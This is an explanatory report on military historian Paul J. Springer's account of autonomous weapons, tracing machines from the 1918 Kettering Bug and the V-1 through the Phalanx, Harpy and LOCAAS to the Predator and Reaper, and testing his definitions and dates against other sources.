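# Paul J. Springer on the history of autonomous weapons, from the Kettering Bug to the Predator

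## Who is Paul Springer, and why does he start the story of autonomous weapons a century ago?

Paul J. Springer is an American military historian who teaches at the US Air Force's Air Command and Staff College, a school for mid-career officers at Maxwell Air Force Base in Alabama. Since the early 2010s he has written about military robots, especially autonomous weapons, which he defines as weapons that choose for themselves when, where and how to use lethal force. He treats them as the latest in a line of unmanned and self-guided arms that began in the First World War with the Kettering Bug, an American pilotless aircraft packed with explosives. Drawing on that history, he warns that machines that hunt and kill without a human decision are close and that militaries will find them hard to resist, and he argues that governments should agree on limits before anyone fields them.

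Springer took his doctorate at Texas A&M University and began his career studying the American treatment of enemy prisoners of war, before he turned to robotics. He explains the change in the preface to *Outsourcing War to Machines* (2018). From 2006 to 2009, during the worst of the fighting in Iraq, he taught history at West Point, the US Army's academy. The great majority of his cadets went to a war zone within a year of graduating, and too many of them, he writes, did not come home. That weighed on him and helped push him towards the Air Force's college. When he told Brian Linn, his dissertation adviser, about the new post, Linn replied that he "had better start examining some topics that the Air Force cares about". He did, and kept his older interests too. His biography at the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), a Philadelphia think tank where he is a non-resident senior fellow,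 lists a book on Civil War prisons and research on the West Point class of 1829 alongside his work on robots. The Conversation's author page, *Paul J. Springer*, credits him with 12 books in print as author or editor.

Springer's opinions are his own, not the Air Force's. The slides for his talk *Thinking about Military History in an Age of Drones, Hackers, and IEDs* open with a disclaimer that they do not represent the views of the government, the Air Force, the college or his colleagues. He jokes that they only marginally reflect his own views, unless the audience really likes them.

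### The two books on robots

The first, *Military Robots and Drones* (2013), is a reference handbook for students. Its opening part runs from imagined machines and automata through industrial robots to the Second World War and the Cold War. The next part covers controversies, including lethal force, the laws of war and "requirements creep", the habit of adding demands to a weapon while engineers are still developing it. The book then surveys the world by region and provides a chronology, biographical sketches and data on particular machines. The sketches include Jacques de Vaucanson, an eighteenth-century French builder of automata, as well as Alan Turing, Isaac Asimov and Barack Obama.

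Anita J. Slack, a librarian at Vincennes University in Indiana, reviewed the handbook for an American Library Association journal. She called its historical perspective and chronology "remarkable" and credited Springer's training as a historian. She noted that he starts with Homer and that his chronology includes early calculating machines and car factory robots, whereas most other books she found kept to ethics or technical detail. She also thought he treated both the machines' advantages and the ethical worries fairly. Her review is good evidence of the book's breadth, but she was advising on what to buy, not checking the dates or the engineering, and her verdict does not apply to the second book.

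In the preface to that second book, *Outsourcing War to Machines* (paperback edition, November 2023), Springer argues that supporters and opponents of military robots are both right. Supporters see the robots as a bloodless way to punish enemies, while opponents fear that leaders will start wars more readily once their own soldiers are out of danger. He recalls that Ronald Reagan and his advisers spent weeks weighing a single night of air strikes on Libya in 1986, knowing that pilots might die. The three presidents in office from 2001 to the time he was writing could send remotely piloted aircraft instead, and together they ordered strikes in at least a dozen countries.

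Springer makes the argument more briefly in a 2015 FPRI essay with the same title as the talk, *Thinking about Military History in an Age of Drones, Hackers, and IEDs*. (IEDs are improvised explosive devices, the homemade bombs of the Iraq war.) He returned to the argument in February 2020 in *AI on the Battlefield?*, a podcast with Jacqueline Whitt of the US Army War College. The podcast is the latest public statement of his position on autonomous weapons found for this report, though he may well have made a later one.

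### Why he goes back to 1918

Springer explains his method with a joke about historians. When asked how many historians it takes to change a light bulb, they start with Edison inventing it in 1879. In *Outsourcing War to Machines*, he complains that too many other works on the subject leave readers thinking that military robots "simply appeared in the skies over Afghanistan" one day.

Springer's (2017) review of *The Drone Debate*, by the political scientists Avery Plaw, Matthew Fricker and Carlos Colon, gives a better idea of what he wants from a history. He recommended the book warmly but found that its historical chapter did not examine why unmanned aircraft have the weaknesses they do. Plaw, Fricker and Colon reported that these aircraft crash more often than piloted ones. Springer objected that they did not explain that leaving out redundant safety equipment saves more money than the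 extra crashes cost. On his account, the accident rate is partly a choice made by designers and buyers.

Springer also starts a century ago because the long history supports his argument. He thinks the war on al-Qaeda rushed robots to the battlefield with little thought for the consequences, but that alone would let readers treat armed robots as an accident of one war. He wants to argue that their development is heading in a particular direction, so he needs a history that shows one. His preface promises that history first, and then the likely futures if the present path does not change. A long history is not enough to support such a forecast, because an earlier machine can resemble a later one without having led to it. The forecast is only as good as the links between the machines.

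### Robots, drones and autonomous weapons

Springer defines a robot as a machine that senses its surroundings and decides for itself how to react. In the podcast he gives the example of about a hundred small robots that could map a city the size of Chicago in roughly a week without a central controller. Each would follow three instructions: move around and report what you see, stay away from other robots, and backtrack if you get trapped.

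A drone in his strict sense does none of this. It follows its instructions whatever happens around it, like the target aircraft that fly a preprogrammed route for gunnery practice. In *Outsourcing War to Machines* he calls "drone" by far the most misused term in the field, because people apply it to the Predator and the larger Reaper, the American aircraft that carried out air strikes in the War on Terror. Those are remotely piloted aircraft, which a human flies from a distance and must deliberately command to fire each missile. He objects partly on moral grounds, because calling such a machine a drone "grammatically absolves the operator", as if the strike had happened by itself.

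He does not always keep to this himself. The word "drone" is in the title of his first book, and in the 2017 review he notes that Plaw and his co-authors say "drones" for simplicity, then writes about "drone strikes" himself. His definitions have also changed slightly. In the second part of the slides, a drone performs a preprogrammed task "with or without human interaction", which is looser than the definition in the 2018 book. The slides also include a middle category, the "robotic system", which makes limited decisions but stays under a human operator's command. The Predator seems to belong in that category.

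Autonomy is how much a machine may decide without human intervention. Springer borrows a scale of ten classes from the engineer Kenzo Nonami and four colleagues. The lowest class is simple remote guidance, which the Pioneer, a small reconnaissance aircraft, had achieved by 1986. The second is the ability to report on one's own condition, as the Predator did from 1995, and the third is the ability to adapt to failures and flight conditions. He credits that third step to the Global Hawk, a very large unarmed reconnaissance aircraft that has corrected its own flight path since 1998. A fully autonomous weapon ranks far above these. Once programmed, it takes no human input and chooses when, where and how to attack. One of his examples is the Patriot air-defence missile battery, which has a mode that lets it fire without waiting for its crew.

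In *Outsourcing War to Machines*, Springer explains another set of terms used in much of the debate about such weapons. With a human "in the loop", a person must approve each use of lethal force, as the Predator's pilot does. With a human "on the loop", the machine operates mostly on its own, but a person can step in. His example is the Global Hawk, which largely handles its own take-offs, flight and landings while an operator stands ready to take over. With a human "out of the loop", the machine acts without a person to approve its actions or step in.

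By these definitions, the Kettering Bug, Springer's own starting point, was at most a drone, and neither a robot nor an autonomous weapon, because it flew a preset course and sensed nothing of its target. Yet in the 2015 essay he counts flying bombs of this kind as the earliest robotic military systems. The Bug may not even qualify as a drone. Springer reports the view of Richard M. Clark, who wrote a study of uninhabited combat aircraft in 2000, that a cruise missile is only a very advanced projectile because it flies just once. By the same reasoning, the Bug would be closer to an artillery shell than to a Predator. It seems best to read Springer's century as two successive but partly overlapping histories, the first of engineers taking the person out of the vehicle, as they did with the Bug, and the second of engineers handing decisions to the machine.

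### The dark triad

Springer accepts some military autonomy. In the podcast he describes what he calls the dark triad of full autonomy, lethality and "offensive intent". He is "perfectly comfortable" with a machine that has any two of these, but he starts "to get very nervous" once a machine can go out, look for targets and kill them with no human input.

Operators use the Predator to attack, but it is not autonomous in the sense that matters, because a person decides to fire and a court or commander can hold that person to account. The Global Hawk flies itself, sometimes deep into dangerous airspace, but it carries no weapons. Its autonomy is also limited, since it goes only where its commanders order and humans control its sensors.

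The US Navy's Phalanx air-defence gun is a harder case because it is autonomous and can kill, but fires only at targets coming towards it. It is a radar-guided Gatling gun that tracks and shoots at incoming missiles on its own, because they move too fast for a human gunner to have a realistic chance of hitting them. An operator stands by, in Springer's words, "to hopefully intervene if something goes wrong".

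Springer's example of all three elements together is the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), an American weapon developed in the 1990s that sought out Soviet-designed vehicles and attacked them without an operator. It did not work very well because it lacked the processing power to keep track of what it had already struck, so it tended to hit the same targets repeatedly. He expects that modern computing could fix this. As of 2018, he wrote, no country had fielded a fully autonomous lethal platform except for defence. That claim depends a good deal on how one classifies weapons that search for a target after launch.

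Springer thinks the third element matters so much mainly because of accountability. Nobody can punish a machine for a mistake, and a wrongful death is the one error for which no restitution is possible. Courts struggle even with human killers, and he points to Lieutenant William Calley, who led the massacre of some 400 civilians at My Lai in Vietnam and spent only a few years under house arrest.

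This is a good argument for keeping a person in charge of killing, but it does not obviously apply only to attack. If a defensive gun kills the wrong people, there is still no one in the machine to punish. Springer himself gives the example of a South African air-defence gun that locked on to the fan of a portable toilet and opened fire on the officers who had come to watch it. The details are doubtful, because the well-known South African accident, at Lohatla in 2007, killed nine soldiers during an exercise, and people usually tell the toilet-fan story about an American gun of the 1980s, the Sergeant York. Either way, the weapon had only two of the three elements.

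His tolerance of defensive guns must therefore rest on something besides accountability. In the 2015 essay he suggests that they exist to stop a threat from the air and not to kill enemy pilots. That is a good argument for guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells, but a weaker one for the Phalanx, which by his own description also shoots at attacking aircraft. A gun that guards a ship in harbour can also guard it on its way to attack someone. Speed is probably a better defence of his position, because only an automatic gun can stop a missile that is seconds away, whereas an attacker can usually wait for a human to decide. The essay ends by calling for an outright ban on "autonomous lethal military robots". That phrase names only two elements of the dark triad and, read literally, would cover the guns he accepted five years later. The dark triad seems to be a clearer statement of what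 he had meant.

### The sequence in outline

Springer's history covers the machines below. The dates come from his essay, slides and 2018 book, and they do not all mark the same kind of event. The V-1's date is the year Germany began firing it at Britain, but the Kettering Bug never reached combat, so its date marks something else. Springer dates the land-based version of the Phalanx to 2003 in the essay and 2007 in the slides.

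| Date | Machine | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 | Kettering Bug | American flying bomb on a preset course |
| 1939 | Teletank | Soviet tank under radio control |
| 1944 | V-1 | German jet-powered flying bomb on a preset course |
| 1944 | Goliath | Small German tracked vehicle that carried explosives under remote control |
| 1963 | Firebee | American target drone; modified target drones carried cameras in the Vietnam era |
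| 1980 | Phalanx | Automatic naval gun against missiles and aircraft |
| 1986 | Pioneer | Remotely piloted reconnaissance aircraft |
| 1995 | Predator | Remotely piloted reconnaissance aircraft, with missiles from 2001 |
| 1998 | Global Hawk | Unarmed reconnaissance aircraft that largely flies itself |
| 2003 or 2007 | Land-based Phalanx | Automatic gun against rockets, shells and mortar rounds |
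| 2007 | Reaper | Larger armed relative of the Predator |
| 2011 | Iron Dome | Israeli system that predicts where rockets will land and intercepts those likely to hit populated areas |

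## Which earlier weapons worked without a human operator?

### The Kettering Bug

In November 1917 George Squier, the US Army's chief signal officer, watched a Navy seaplane fly more than seven miles under automatic control. He wanted something similar for the Army and appointed four men to study the idea. Three reported against it. The fourth, Charles Kettering, who had invented the self-starter for cars, wrote a favourable report and got the contract. This account comes from Werrell's *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile* (1985), which Springer cites on both the Kettering Bug and the German V-1.

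Kettering's team in Dayton, Ohio, built the Bug, a biplane about twelve feet long, out of wood, cardboard, muslin and brown paper. It carried 180 pounds of explosive. Before launch, the crew allowed for the wind, worked out the distance to the target and set a counter. The Bug ran along a track on a four-wheeled dolly until it lifted off. A gyroscope kept it level and on its heading, while a sensitive barometer controlled its altitude. Suction from the engine's crankcase worked a set of bellows that moved the control surfaces. According to Taint (2018) in *Twenty-Five Years Ahead of Its Time*, Kettering took parts for the prototype from his own pipe organ and player piano. A small propeller turned by the airflow drove the counter, which came from the National Cash Register Company. When the counter reached the set number, the mechanism cut the ignition and released the wings, and the fuselage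 fell with its bomb.

Springer writes that the Bug flew for a set number of minutes. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Kettering Aerial Torpedo “Bug”* gives the same account, while Smithsonian magazine's *Unmanned Drones Have Been Around Since World War I* describes a mechanism that counted engine turns. Werrell describes an air-driven counter, and he is probably right, since his technical account is the most detailed of the three. A clock would have dropped the Bug short whenever the engine ran slowly, whereas a counter in the airflow allows for airspeed, though neither allows for a change in the wind.

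The fifty-mile range Springer gives for the Bug was a design goal. Taint traces it to a meeting on Christmas Eve 1917, when Kettering set out what he wanted, and Parsch (2005), in *Dayton Wright/Kettering Liberty Eagle ("Bug")*, also treats it as a goal. Clark, whom Springer cites for this passage, gives about 40 miles, and the museum gives 75. No Bug flew fifty miles towards a target. One covered more than sixty miles on 4 October 1918, but it flew in wide circles and came down near Xenia, Ohio, twenty-odd miles from its launch point. Local people searched for the missing pilot until an Army officer pointed to a colleague in a flying jacket and said that this man had bailed out. The next day Squier, writing to the Army's chief of staff, compared the new weapon to the invention of gunpowder.

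Springer adds that the Bug rarely struck within a mile of its target. It is easy to see why it would have missed. A heading error of one degree over fifty miles puts a weapon 50 × tan 1°, or about 0.9 miles, to one side. Wind could do more harm. At the 55 miles an hour that Clark gives as the cruising speed, the flight would take about 55 minutes, so an unforeseen wind of ten miles an hour would carry the Bug roughly nine miles off. (The museum gives a top speed of 120 miles an hour, which would cut that to about four.)

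The Army's tests never progressed to the series of long shots at distant targets that Springer's wording suggests. Werrell counts two successes in six attempts at Dayton, one in four on Long Island and four in fourteen in Florida in 1919, or seven in 24. Hill Air Force Base's *Science at War* gives the same result for Florida. Clark's figure of eight in 36 mistakenly includes the Navy's separate tests. A flight could count as a success without going far. The best Dayton flight covered about 500 yards, as intended, and three of the four successful Florida flights went two miles or less. The fourth went sixteen miles before the engine failed. Most Bugs crashed too early for anyone to learn how accurate they were.

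### The V-1

Springer says the Germans "greatly improved the idea" by the end of the Second World War. The V-1 certainly used the same kind of guidance as the Bug. A magnetic compass set the course, a barometric device set the height, and a gyroscopic autopilot worked the rudder and elevators. A small propeller measured the distance, then triggered charges that locked the controls and put the bomb into a dive. However, Werrell traces the V-1 to Paul Schmidt, a German inventor who began work on its pulsejet engine in 1928, and reports no influence from Kettering. The two machines seem to be separate solutions to the same problem, which weakens the case that the Bug was an ancestor of later weapons.

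Germany fired 10,492 V-1s at Britain between June 1944 and March 1945. About 2,000 crashed soon after take-off. The defenders saw 7,488 and brought down 3,957 of them, a little over half. Some 2,419 reached the London area, and the bombs killed 6,184 civilians. In July 1944, ground-launched V-1s fell an average of 7.9 miles from the aiming point, which was accurate enough only for hitting a very large city.

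Nothing on board sensed the target, so the Germans depended on agents to report where the bombs fell. Britain had captured those agents, and their reports that the bombs were overshooting encouraged the Germans to shorten the range. German plots based on these reports put the centre of the impacts on Tower Bridge, the aiming point, when it was about four miles south-south-east of there.

Springer describes the V-1s as "easy pickings" for fighters and says the best countermeasure was to fly alongside and tip the bomb over. Flying Officer K. Collis flipped one with the wing of his Spitfire on 23 June 1944, and another pilot used his aircraft's slipstream four days later. Werrell calls this method "less orthodox", and pilots usually shot at the bombs instead. A wing commander quoted in TracesOfWar's *The Rise and Fall of Hitlers Flying Bombs* said his pilots missed from beyond 200 yards and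 risked damage from flying debris if they came closer. By one British estimate, a V-1 was eight times as hard to attack as a piloted aircraft, though Werrell suspects some exaggeration.

Fighters were not clearly the best defence either. Over the whole campaign they destroyed about 1,847 bombs, anti-aircraft guns about 1,878 and barrage balloons about 232. The guns did badly at first. On the first full day of heavy attacks, according to the official despatch in The London Gazette (1948), the defences brought down 33 bombs, but eleven of them still fell in built-up London. In mid-July the British moved the guns to the coast. They also acquired better American radar, predictors that calculated where to aim, and proximity fuses, which burst a shell when it came near its target. The guns downed 17 per cent of their targets in the first week after the move and 74 per cent by the end of August.

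The best defense against the V-1, an unmanned weapon, was a partly automatic gun battery. There is also a stronger case for calling the battery, rather than the V-1, a forerunner of the Phalanx, the naval gun that Springer places much later in his sequence.

### From preset guidance to homing

The Americans rebuilt the V-1 from salvaged parts and found that its preset guidance was not very accurate. In wartime tests, their copy missed by an average of more than eight miles at a range of 127 miles. After the war, they reduced the average miss to five miles at a range of 150 miles. When operators tracked the bomb by radar and corrected its course by radio, the average miss was a quarter of a mile at 100 miles. Adding an operator was the simplest way to improve a self-acting weapon, and James Doolittle, later a famous bomber commander, had recommended radio control in his report on the Bug.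 Germany took the same approach with the Fritz X, a radio-guided bomb that badly damaged the US cruiser *Savannah* off Salerno in 1943. The Hoover Institution places that attack near the start of the era of precision weapons.

Homing again made it possible to do without an operator. In 1943 American aircraft began dropping the Fido torpedo on submerged submarines. It had four underwater microphones around its body and steered towards the side where the noise was louder. Germany's Zaunkönig torpedo homed on the propeller noise of escort ships. Submarine crews had orders to dive and keep quiet after firing it, in case it homed on their own submarine. The US Navy's Bat, a glide bomb of 1945, carried its own radar, but a crewman chose the target ship before release.

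Springer's 2015 essay skips homing torpedoes and goes from the V-1 to the camera-carrying drones of the Vietnam era. That is a pity, because homing matters more to his subject than the Kettering Bug does. A V-1 hit whatever lay at the end of its course, while a Zaunkönig torpedo picked its target after launch. It had only one crude rule for doing so, which was to go after a ship that made the right sort of noise, even if that was not the ship the crew meant to hit.

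LOCAAS, the American munition of the 1990s, was a far more elaborate version of the same thing. This small jet-powered missile could search an area with a laser scanner, build a three-dimensional picture of what lay below and compare it with stored shapes of military vehicles. Springer says in his podcast that it fired several rounds before its body became "the fourth and final strike platform", but LOCAAS is usually described as having a single warhead that could form a long rod, a slug or a spray of fragments. He may have been thinking of the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, an American cluster bomb whose submunitions each release four heat-seeking projectiles.

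Springer's complaint that LOCAAS kept hitting the same targets is more plausible. A single missile cannot hit anything twice because it destroys itself in its first attack, but several missiles searching separately can all pick the same tank. Air Force researchers were studying this problem in simulations around 2000 and looked at having the munitions share what they had found. Duplicate strikes were therefore a known weakness of the concept, but this research doesn't show that they happened in live tests. The Air Force never put LOCAAS into service.

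### Automatic air defence

Fighter pilots in 1944 had about six minutes to catch a V-1 between the coast and London. A modern anti-ship missile such as the French Exocet flies at roughly 300 metres a second, so it crosses the Phalanx gun's effective range of about 1,500 metres in about five seconds. In that time the gun has to find the missile, aim and hit it. The Phalanx uses one radar to search and another to track both the target and its own shells, so that it can correct its aim as it fires. Springer gives its rate of fire as up to 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second.

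Springer's argument that speed forced the Navy to automate the Phalanx gun is sound, but people still decide whether to switch it on, and that decision can also be fatal. When two Iraqi missiles hit the US frigate *Stark* in 1987 and killed 37 sailors, the ship's Phalanx was on standby.

The land version works the same way against mortar bombs and rockets. Springer's date of 2003 for its deployment looks too early, because the Army began adapting the gun only in 2004, after insurgents in Iraq started shelling American bases. The gun fires shells that self-destruct in the air so that those that miss don't fall on the surrounding city.

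Iron Dome has a little more time to react, since towns near Gaza get about fifteen seconds' warning of a rocket and those further away get longer. Its radar tracks the first part of the rocket's path, and a computer calculates where it will land. Springer stresses that the system itself determines which rockets are worth intercepting. By most accounts, though, a crew normally authorises the launch, so Iron Dome as Israel uses it is less autonomous than he makes it sound.

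The Patriot covers a larger area and can engage aircraft as well as missiles, which makes a wrong identification more likely to kill someone. In March 2003 a Patriot battery's computer classified a returning British Tornado as a missile. The American crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. The case is a problem for anyone who relies on a human in the loop to catch such errors, because the crew did not catch this one.

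Springer's story of the South African gun and the toilet fan seems to merge two events. At Lohatla in October 2007, a 35-millimetre Oerlikon gun fired out of control, killing nine people and wounding 14. They were troops taking part in an exercise, not visiting leaders in a stand. Early press reports raised the possibility of a software fault, while officials blamed a mechanical failure, and neither explanation involves a fan.

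In one story about the Sergeant York, a gun the Pentagon cancelled in 1985, the turret swung towards the reviewing stand during a demonstration. The officers dived for cover, but the gun did not fire.

Springer's general point holds without the anecdote. In 1996 a US Navy attack aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* when the ship's Phalanx locked on to the aircraft instead and shot it down. Both crew members ejected safely. Even a purely defensive gun that follows its rules exactly can fire on its own side.

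### Had anyone fielded an offensive autonomous weapon?

In 2015 Springer wrote that machines with autonomous control over lethal decisions had been "designed and tested but not yet fielded". His 2018 book made an exception for defensive systems, and in 2020 he still said that no one had fielded a weapon with all three elements of his dark triad.

Israel's Harpy is the main problem for this claim. It is a small propeller-driven aircraft with a warhead, in service since about 1990, and Israel has sold it to several countries, including China and India. A crew launches it from a truck towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles there, searching for radar signals that match its stored list, and dives into the source when it finds one, without anyone approving the particular target. The idea was already old. Werrell records that in about 1933 the Royal Air Force gave its lowest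 research priority to a missile that would home on enemy radio stations.

Springer uses LOCAAS as his example of the dark triad, and if LOCAAS qualifies, so does Harpy. One can argue that Harpy does not count because people choose the area and the type of target, and because it attacks equipment (although a radar usually has a crew), but LOCAAS would have worked within the same limits. By that standard, Springer's statement was wrong by about 25 years when he first made it. He could have defended the narrower claim that no country was known to have fielded a machine that hunted people or ordinary vehicles over a wide area without supervision.

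The evidence does not establish that the first killing by an autonomous weapon took place in Libya in 2020, although many news reports drew that conclusion from a United Nations report. In that report, published in March 2021, a panel of experts wrote that forces allied to the Tripoli government had used armed drones and other weapons, including the Turkish Kargu-2, against retreating troops the year before. The panel described the Kargu-2 as able to attack without a data link to its operator, but did not establish that it had been in that mode or had killed anyone. The manufacturer said that an operator has to approve each attack.

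There is much more evidence from Ukraine, most of it about partial autonomy. By 2025 both sides were using small attack drones with terminal guidance. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the drone's computer follows it for the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the radio link. In July 2025 the American company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 such guidance kits. Since a person chooses the target, these drones are closer to the Bat of 1945 than to Harpy.

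The Ukrainian company Saker said in 2023 that its Scout drone had already attacked vehicles without human control, on a small scale. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service published an analysis of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it had recovered near Sumy. The drone navigated by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground, and according to the service it could also find and select targets by itself. If so, Russia had fielded an offensive autonomous weapon by Springer's definition, one meant to attack more kinds of targets than just radars. However, this evidence comes from an enemy's examination of wreckage, and it shows more about what the drone could do than about how often Russian crews let it choose targets.

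## How did reconnaissance drones lead to the Predator and Reaper?

### Lightning Bugs over China and Vietnam

In September 1959, two officers on the US Air Force staff were worried about what would happen if the Soviet Union captured the pilot of a U-2 spy plane. A contractor asked them about putting cameras in the Firebee, a small pilotless jet used as a practice target. Neither officer knew anything about it. Ryan Aeronautical, which made the Firebee, submitted a proposal in April 1960. Two weeks later, a Soviet missile brought down the U-2 of Francis Gary Powers, whose capture and trial embarrassed the US government for months. This account comes from Ehrhard's *Air Force UAVs* (2010), which draws on declassified documents and interviews.

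The Pentagon rejected the first project to save money for a faster piloted spy plane. But in February 1962, Ryan received money from a secret intelligence budget to convert four Firebees, and the system was ready in 91 days. The Air Force later called these drones Lightning Bugs.

A Hercules transport carried the Lightning Bug under its wing and released it in the air. The drone followed a programmed course at 500 to 600 knots, above 50,000 feet on some missions and as low as 300 feet on others, while operators aboard the Hercules monitored it. Its camera used film, so the drone had to return before anyone could see the pictures. At the end of the flight it opened a parachute, and from 1966 a helicopter tried to catch it in mid-air. At first the Air Force lost 40 per cent of the drones during recovery, but by 1972 the method worked more than 98 per cent of the time. Each mission directly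 involved almost 30 people, and commanders waited days for useful pictures.

Ehrhard puts the total at more than 3,400 combat sorties in one place and more than 3,500 in another. The lower figure better fits his statement that 2,369 low-altitude flights made up almost 70 per cent of the total. The Air Force lost 200 drones in combat, roughly one for every 17 sorties. Some lasted much longer. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *RPAs in Southeast Asia*, a drone called Tom Cat flew 68 missions over North Vietnam before anti-aircraft fire brought it down over Hanoi.

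Navigation was the drones' main weakness. The typical error was three per cent of the distance flown, or six miles after 200 miles. This mattered little at 50,000 feet, but a low-flying drone had to pass within a mile of its target to get a useful picture. Before the ceasefire of 1973, the drones covered fewer than half of their planned targets.

The drone flights over China began in August 1964. American leaders wanted to know about China's air defences and nuclear programme, and they feared that its army would enter the war in Vietnam as it had in Korea. Pilots from Taiwan were already flying U-2s over China for the CIA, and Chinese missiles eventually shot down five of the planes. According to HistoryNet, the Americans considered an unmanned flight less provocative than a piloted one. The drones left their base with Taiwanese markings. The first seven missions produced two reels of film.

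Springer writes that whenever China shot down an American reconnaissance drone, it publicized the success but had no captured pilot to complete the propaganda victory. The first shootdown, on 15 November 1964, supports his account. It made the front page of the *New York Times* but caused little controversy, and American officials said they were baffled by China's charge. They had sent the drone partly to provoke the defences and study how the Chinese intercepted it, a mission nobody would have given a pilot. Flying without a pilot reduced the political risk of these intrusions but did not remove it. President Nixon stopped them in July 1971, when he was preparing to visit Beijing.

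Ehrhard thinks the drones saved some American pilots, but argues that commanders would mostly not have sent piloted aircraft on these missions. In February 1966 one drone flew over North Vietnam as bait and transmitted a missile's guidance and fuse signals until the explosion destroyed it. During the heavy bombing of December 1972, under monsoon cloud, drones flew 77 reconnaissance sorties, compared with 12 by piloted Phantoms. Over the whole war, though, drones made only about three per cent of reconnaissance flights.

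Springer says that these aircraft "really were drones" in his strict sense, which is right for most of the flying. But from June 1972 some carried a television camera in the nose, and an officer in the Hercules could use the picture to correct the course. As with the rebuilt V-1s after 1945, the engineers improved accuracy by giving a person a larger role.

### How the Predator came about

Springer's essay covers the period from Vietnam to the Predator in a few lines. He writes that shortly after the war, the United States began work on remotely piloted aircraft that could react to events on the ground. The essay does not mention that all of the Air Force's drone programmes had ended by 1979. Tactical Air Command, which ran the Air Force's fighters, had won control of the drones three years earlier, in July 1976, after years of fighting for it.

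Ehrhard gives several reasons for the drones' decline. They were expensive and could not cope with the Soviet defences in Europe. Satellites took over much of the spying, and European air traffic controllers would not let a long-endurance drone share the sky with airliners. He rejects the popular explanation that pilots killed off the drones to protect their jobs, and says he found no significant obstruction. He was a retired Air Force colonel working for its chief of staff, so he may have been inclined to think well of the service. His own study records that in 1962 the head of Tactical Air Command "wanted no part of unmanned aircraft". But the same command later fought hard to get them, which is difficult to explain if prejudice was the main problem.

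The Predator came from a different designer and a different kind of aircraft. In the 1980s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, hired Abraham Karem, an Israeli engineer, to build a slow propeller-driven aircraft that could stay up for a very long time. His Amber flew for nearly 40 hours in June 1988. The Navy, which had helped pay for it, lost interest, and the programme died after Congress froze drone spending. Karem put his earnings into an export version, the Gnat 750, and nearly went bankrupt before a larger contractor bought the designs. When Yugoslavia broke up, the CIA could get Gnats to Bosnia quickly because the company had already built some for Turkey.

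The Predator was a larger Gnat with two important additions, GPS navigation and satellite communications. GPS solved the navigation problem that had troubled the Lightning Bug. The satellite link carried commands and pictures, so the crew no longer had to be within radio range. The Pentagon wanted the Predator to stay over a place 500 nautical miles away for 24 hours. It could circle and send live video all day, whereas the Lightning Bug took photographs as it passed.

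The Predator first flew in July 1994 and was flying over the Balkans from Albania by the summer of 1995. (Ehrhard's text supports Springer's date for the deployment, although the preface to Ehrhard's study says 1994.) Springer says the aircraft "entered service" in 1995, which slightly overstates its status, because an Army intelligence battalion was still running it as a trial. He also mentions "initial hiccups", and the unit lost two aircraft within a few days that August. By 1999, over Kosovo, Predators were finding targets for piloted aircraft to bomb.

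The Lightning Bug showed that unmanned reconnaissance could work in a war. The Predator served the same purpose but was not developed from the Lightning Bug and shared very little of its engineering.

### Arming the Predator

During the Kosovo war, a Predator crew could watch a target and then lose it while waiting for a bomber. General John Jumper, who had commanded American air forces in Europe during the war, decided in 2000 that the Predator should carry its own missile. Government lawyers first had to determine whether an armed Predator would violate the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range ground-launched cruise missiles. They concluded that it would not, in part because it was an aircraft that returned to base and landed.

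Springer dates the tests of the Hellfire, a laser-guided anti-tank missile, to 2001. A Predator first launched one in flight on 16 February, almost seven months before the attacks of 11 September. Armed Predators were flying over Afghanistan in October. The Reaper, which Springer dates to 2007, can carry four Hellfires and two 500-pound bombs, while the Predator carried two Hellfires.

Two people normally operate a Predator during a strike. The pilot flies it and fires the Hellfire missile, while the sensor operator works the camera and keeps a laser spot on the target. The missile steers itself towards the reflected light. Its flight may last half a minute, and for much of that time the sensor operator can still redirect it by moving the spot if a bystander appears. In military operations, a commander elsewhere usually has to approve the attack first, often with advice from a lawyer and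 from analysts watching the same video. The aircraft's computers hold a course or a circling pattern and fly a preset route if the satellite link fails, but they do not choose whom to attack.

Springer is right that a person decides to fire, but several people share the decision and any of them can get it wrong. In February 2010 a Predator crew in Nevada spent hours watching three vehicles in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, and told the ground force that the passengers were hostile. The ground commander ordered a helicopter attack that killed as many as 23 civilians. The American inquiry criticised the Predator crew's reporting.

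### Autonomy did not rise steadily

Unlike the armed, remotely piloted Predator, the Global Hawk flies itself and carries no weapons. According to *The Drone Revolution Revisited* (Holland Michel and Gettinger, 2016), it has a 40-metre wingspan and stays up for more than 34 hours at about 18,300 metres. It follows a preloaded flight plan, though a pilot on the ground can redirect it.

Autonomy did not rise steadily from the Kettering Bug to the Predator. The Kettering Bug had no operator once it left its track, the Lightning Bug had a few people watching it, and the Predator has a crew throughout its flight. The Kettering Bug only had to fly straight and fall. The Predator needs more human decisions because it does more, and its crew has to work out such things as who is in a house.

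By Springer's definition the Bug was not autonomous, so he could fairly leave it out of the comparison. But later aircraft did not become steadily more autonomous either. Boeing's Condor, an experimental aircraft with a 200-foot wingspan, took off, flew and landed under the control of its own computers in the late 1980s. When its rudder jammed at full deflection, the software moved the other control surfaces to compensate and landed it safely. Springer credits the ability to adapt to failures to the Global Hawk in 1998, but Ehrhard's account of the Condor puts it about ten years earlier. The Condor never entered service, while the much less autonomous Predator did.

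The D-21, an earlier reconnaissance drone, was built to cross China and return with no one guiding it, flying at more than three times the speed of sound. The Air Force sent four between 1969 and 1971 and recovered no film from any of them. The first failed to turn around and flew on until it ran out of fuel somewhere over Siberia.

Drones gradually took over some tasks from their operators. The Army's Gray Eagle, a relative of the Predator, takes off and lands automatically. But people still decided whether to fire, so progress in automatic flight is weak evidence that automatic killing will follow.

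### Why adoption came when it did

The Predator had flown more than 6,600 combat hours in five deployments before September 2001. The decision to arm it grew out of the Kosovo war, and the prototype of the Reaper first flew in February 2001. Springer's claim in *Outsourcing War to Machines* that the war on al-Qaeda rushed robots to the battlefield therefore does not explain the Predator's origin.

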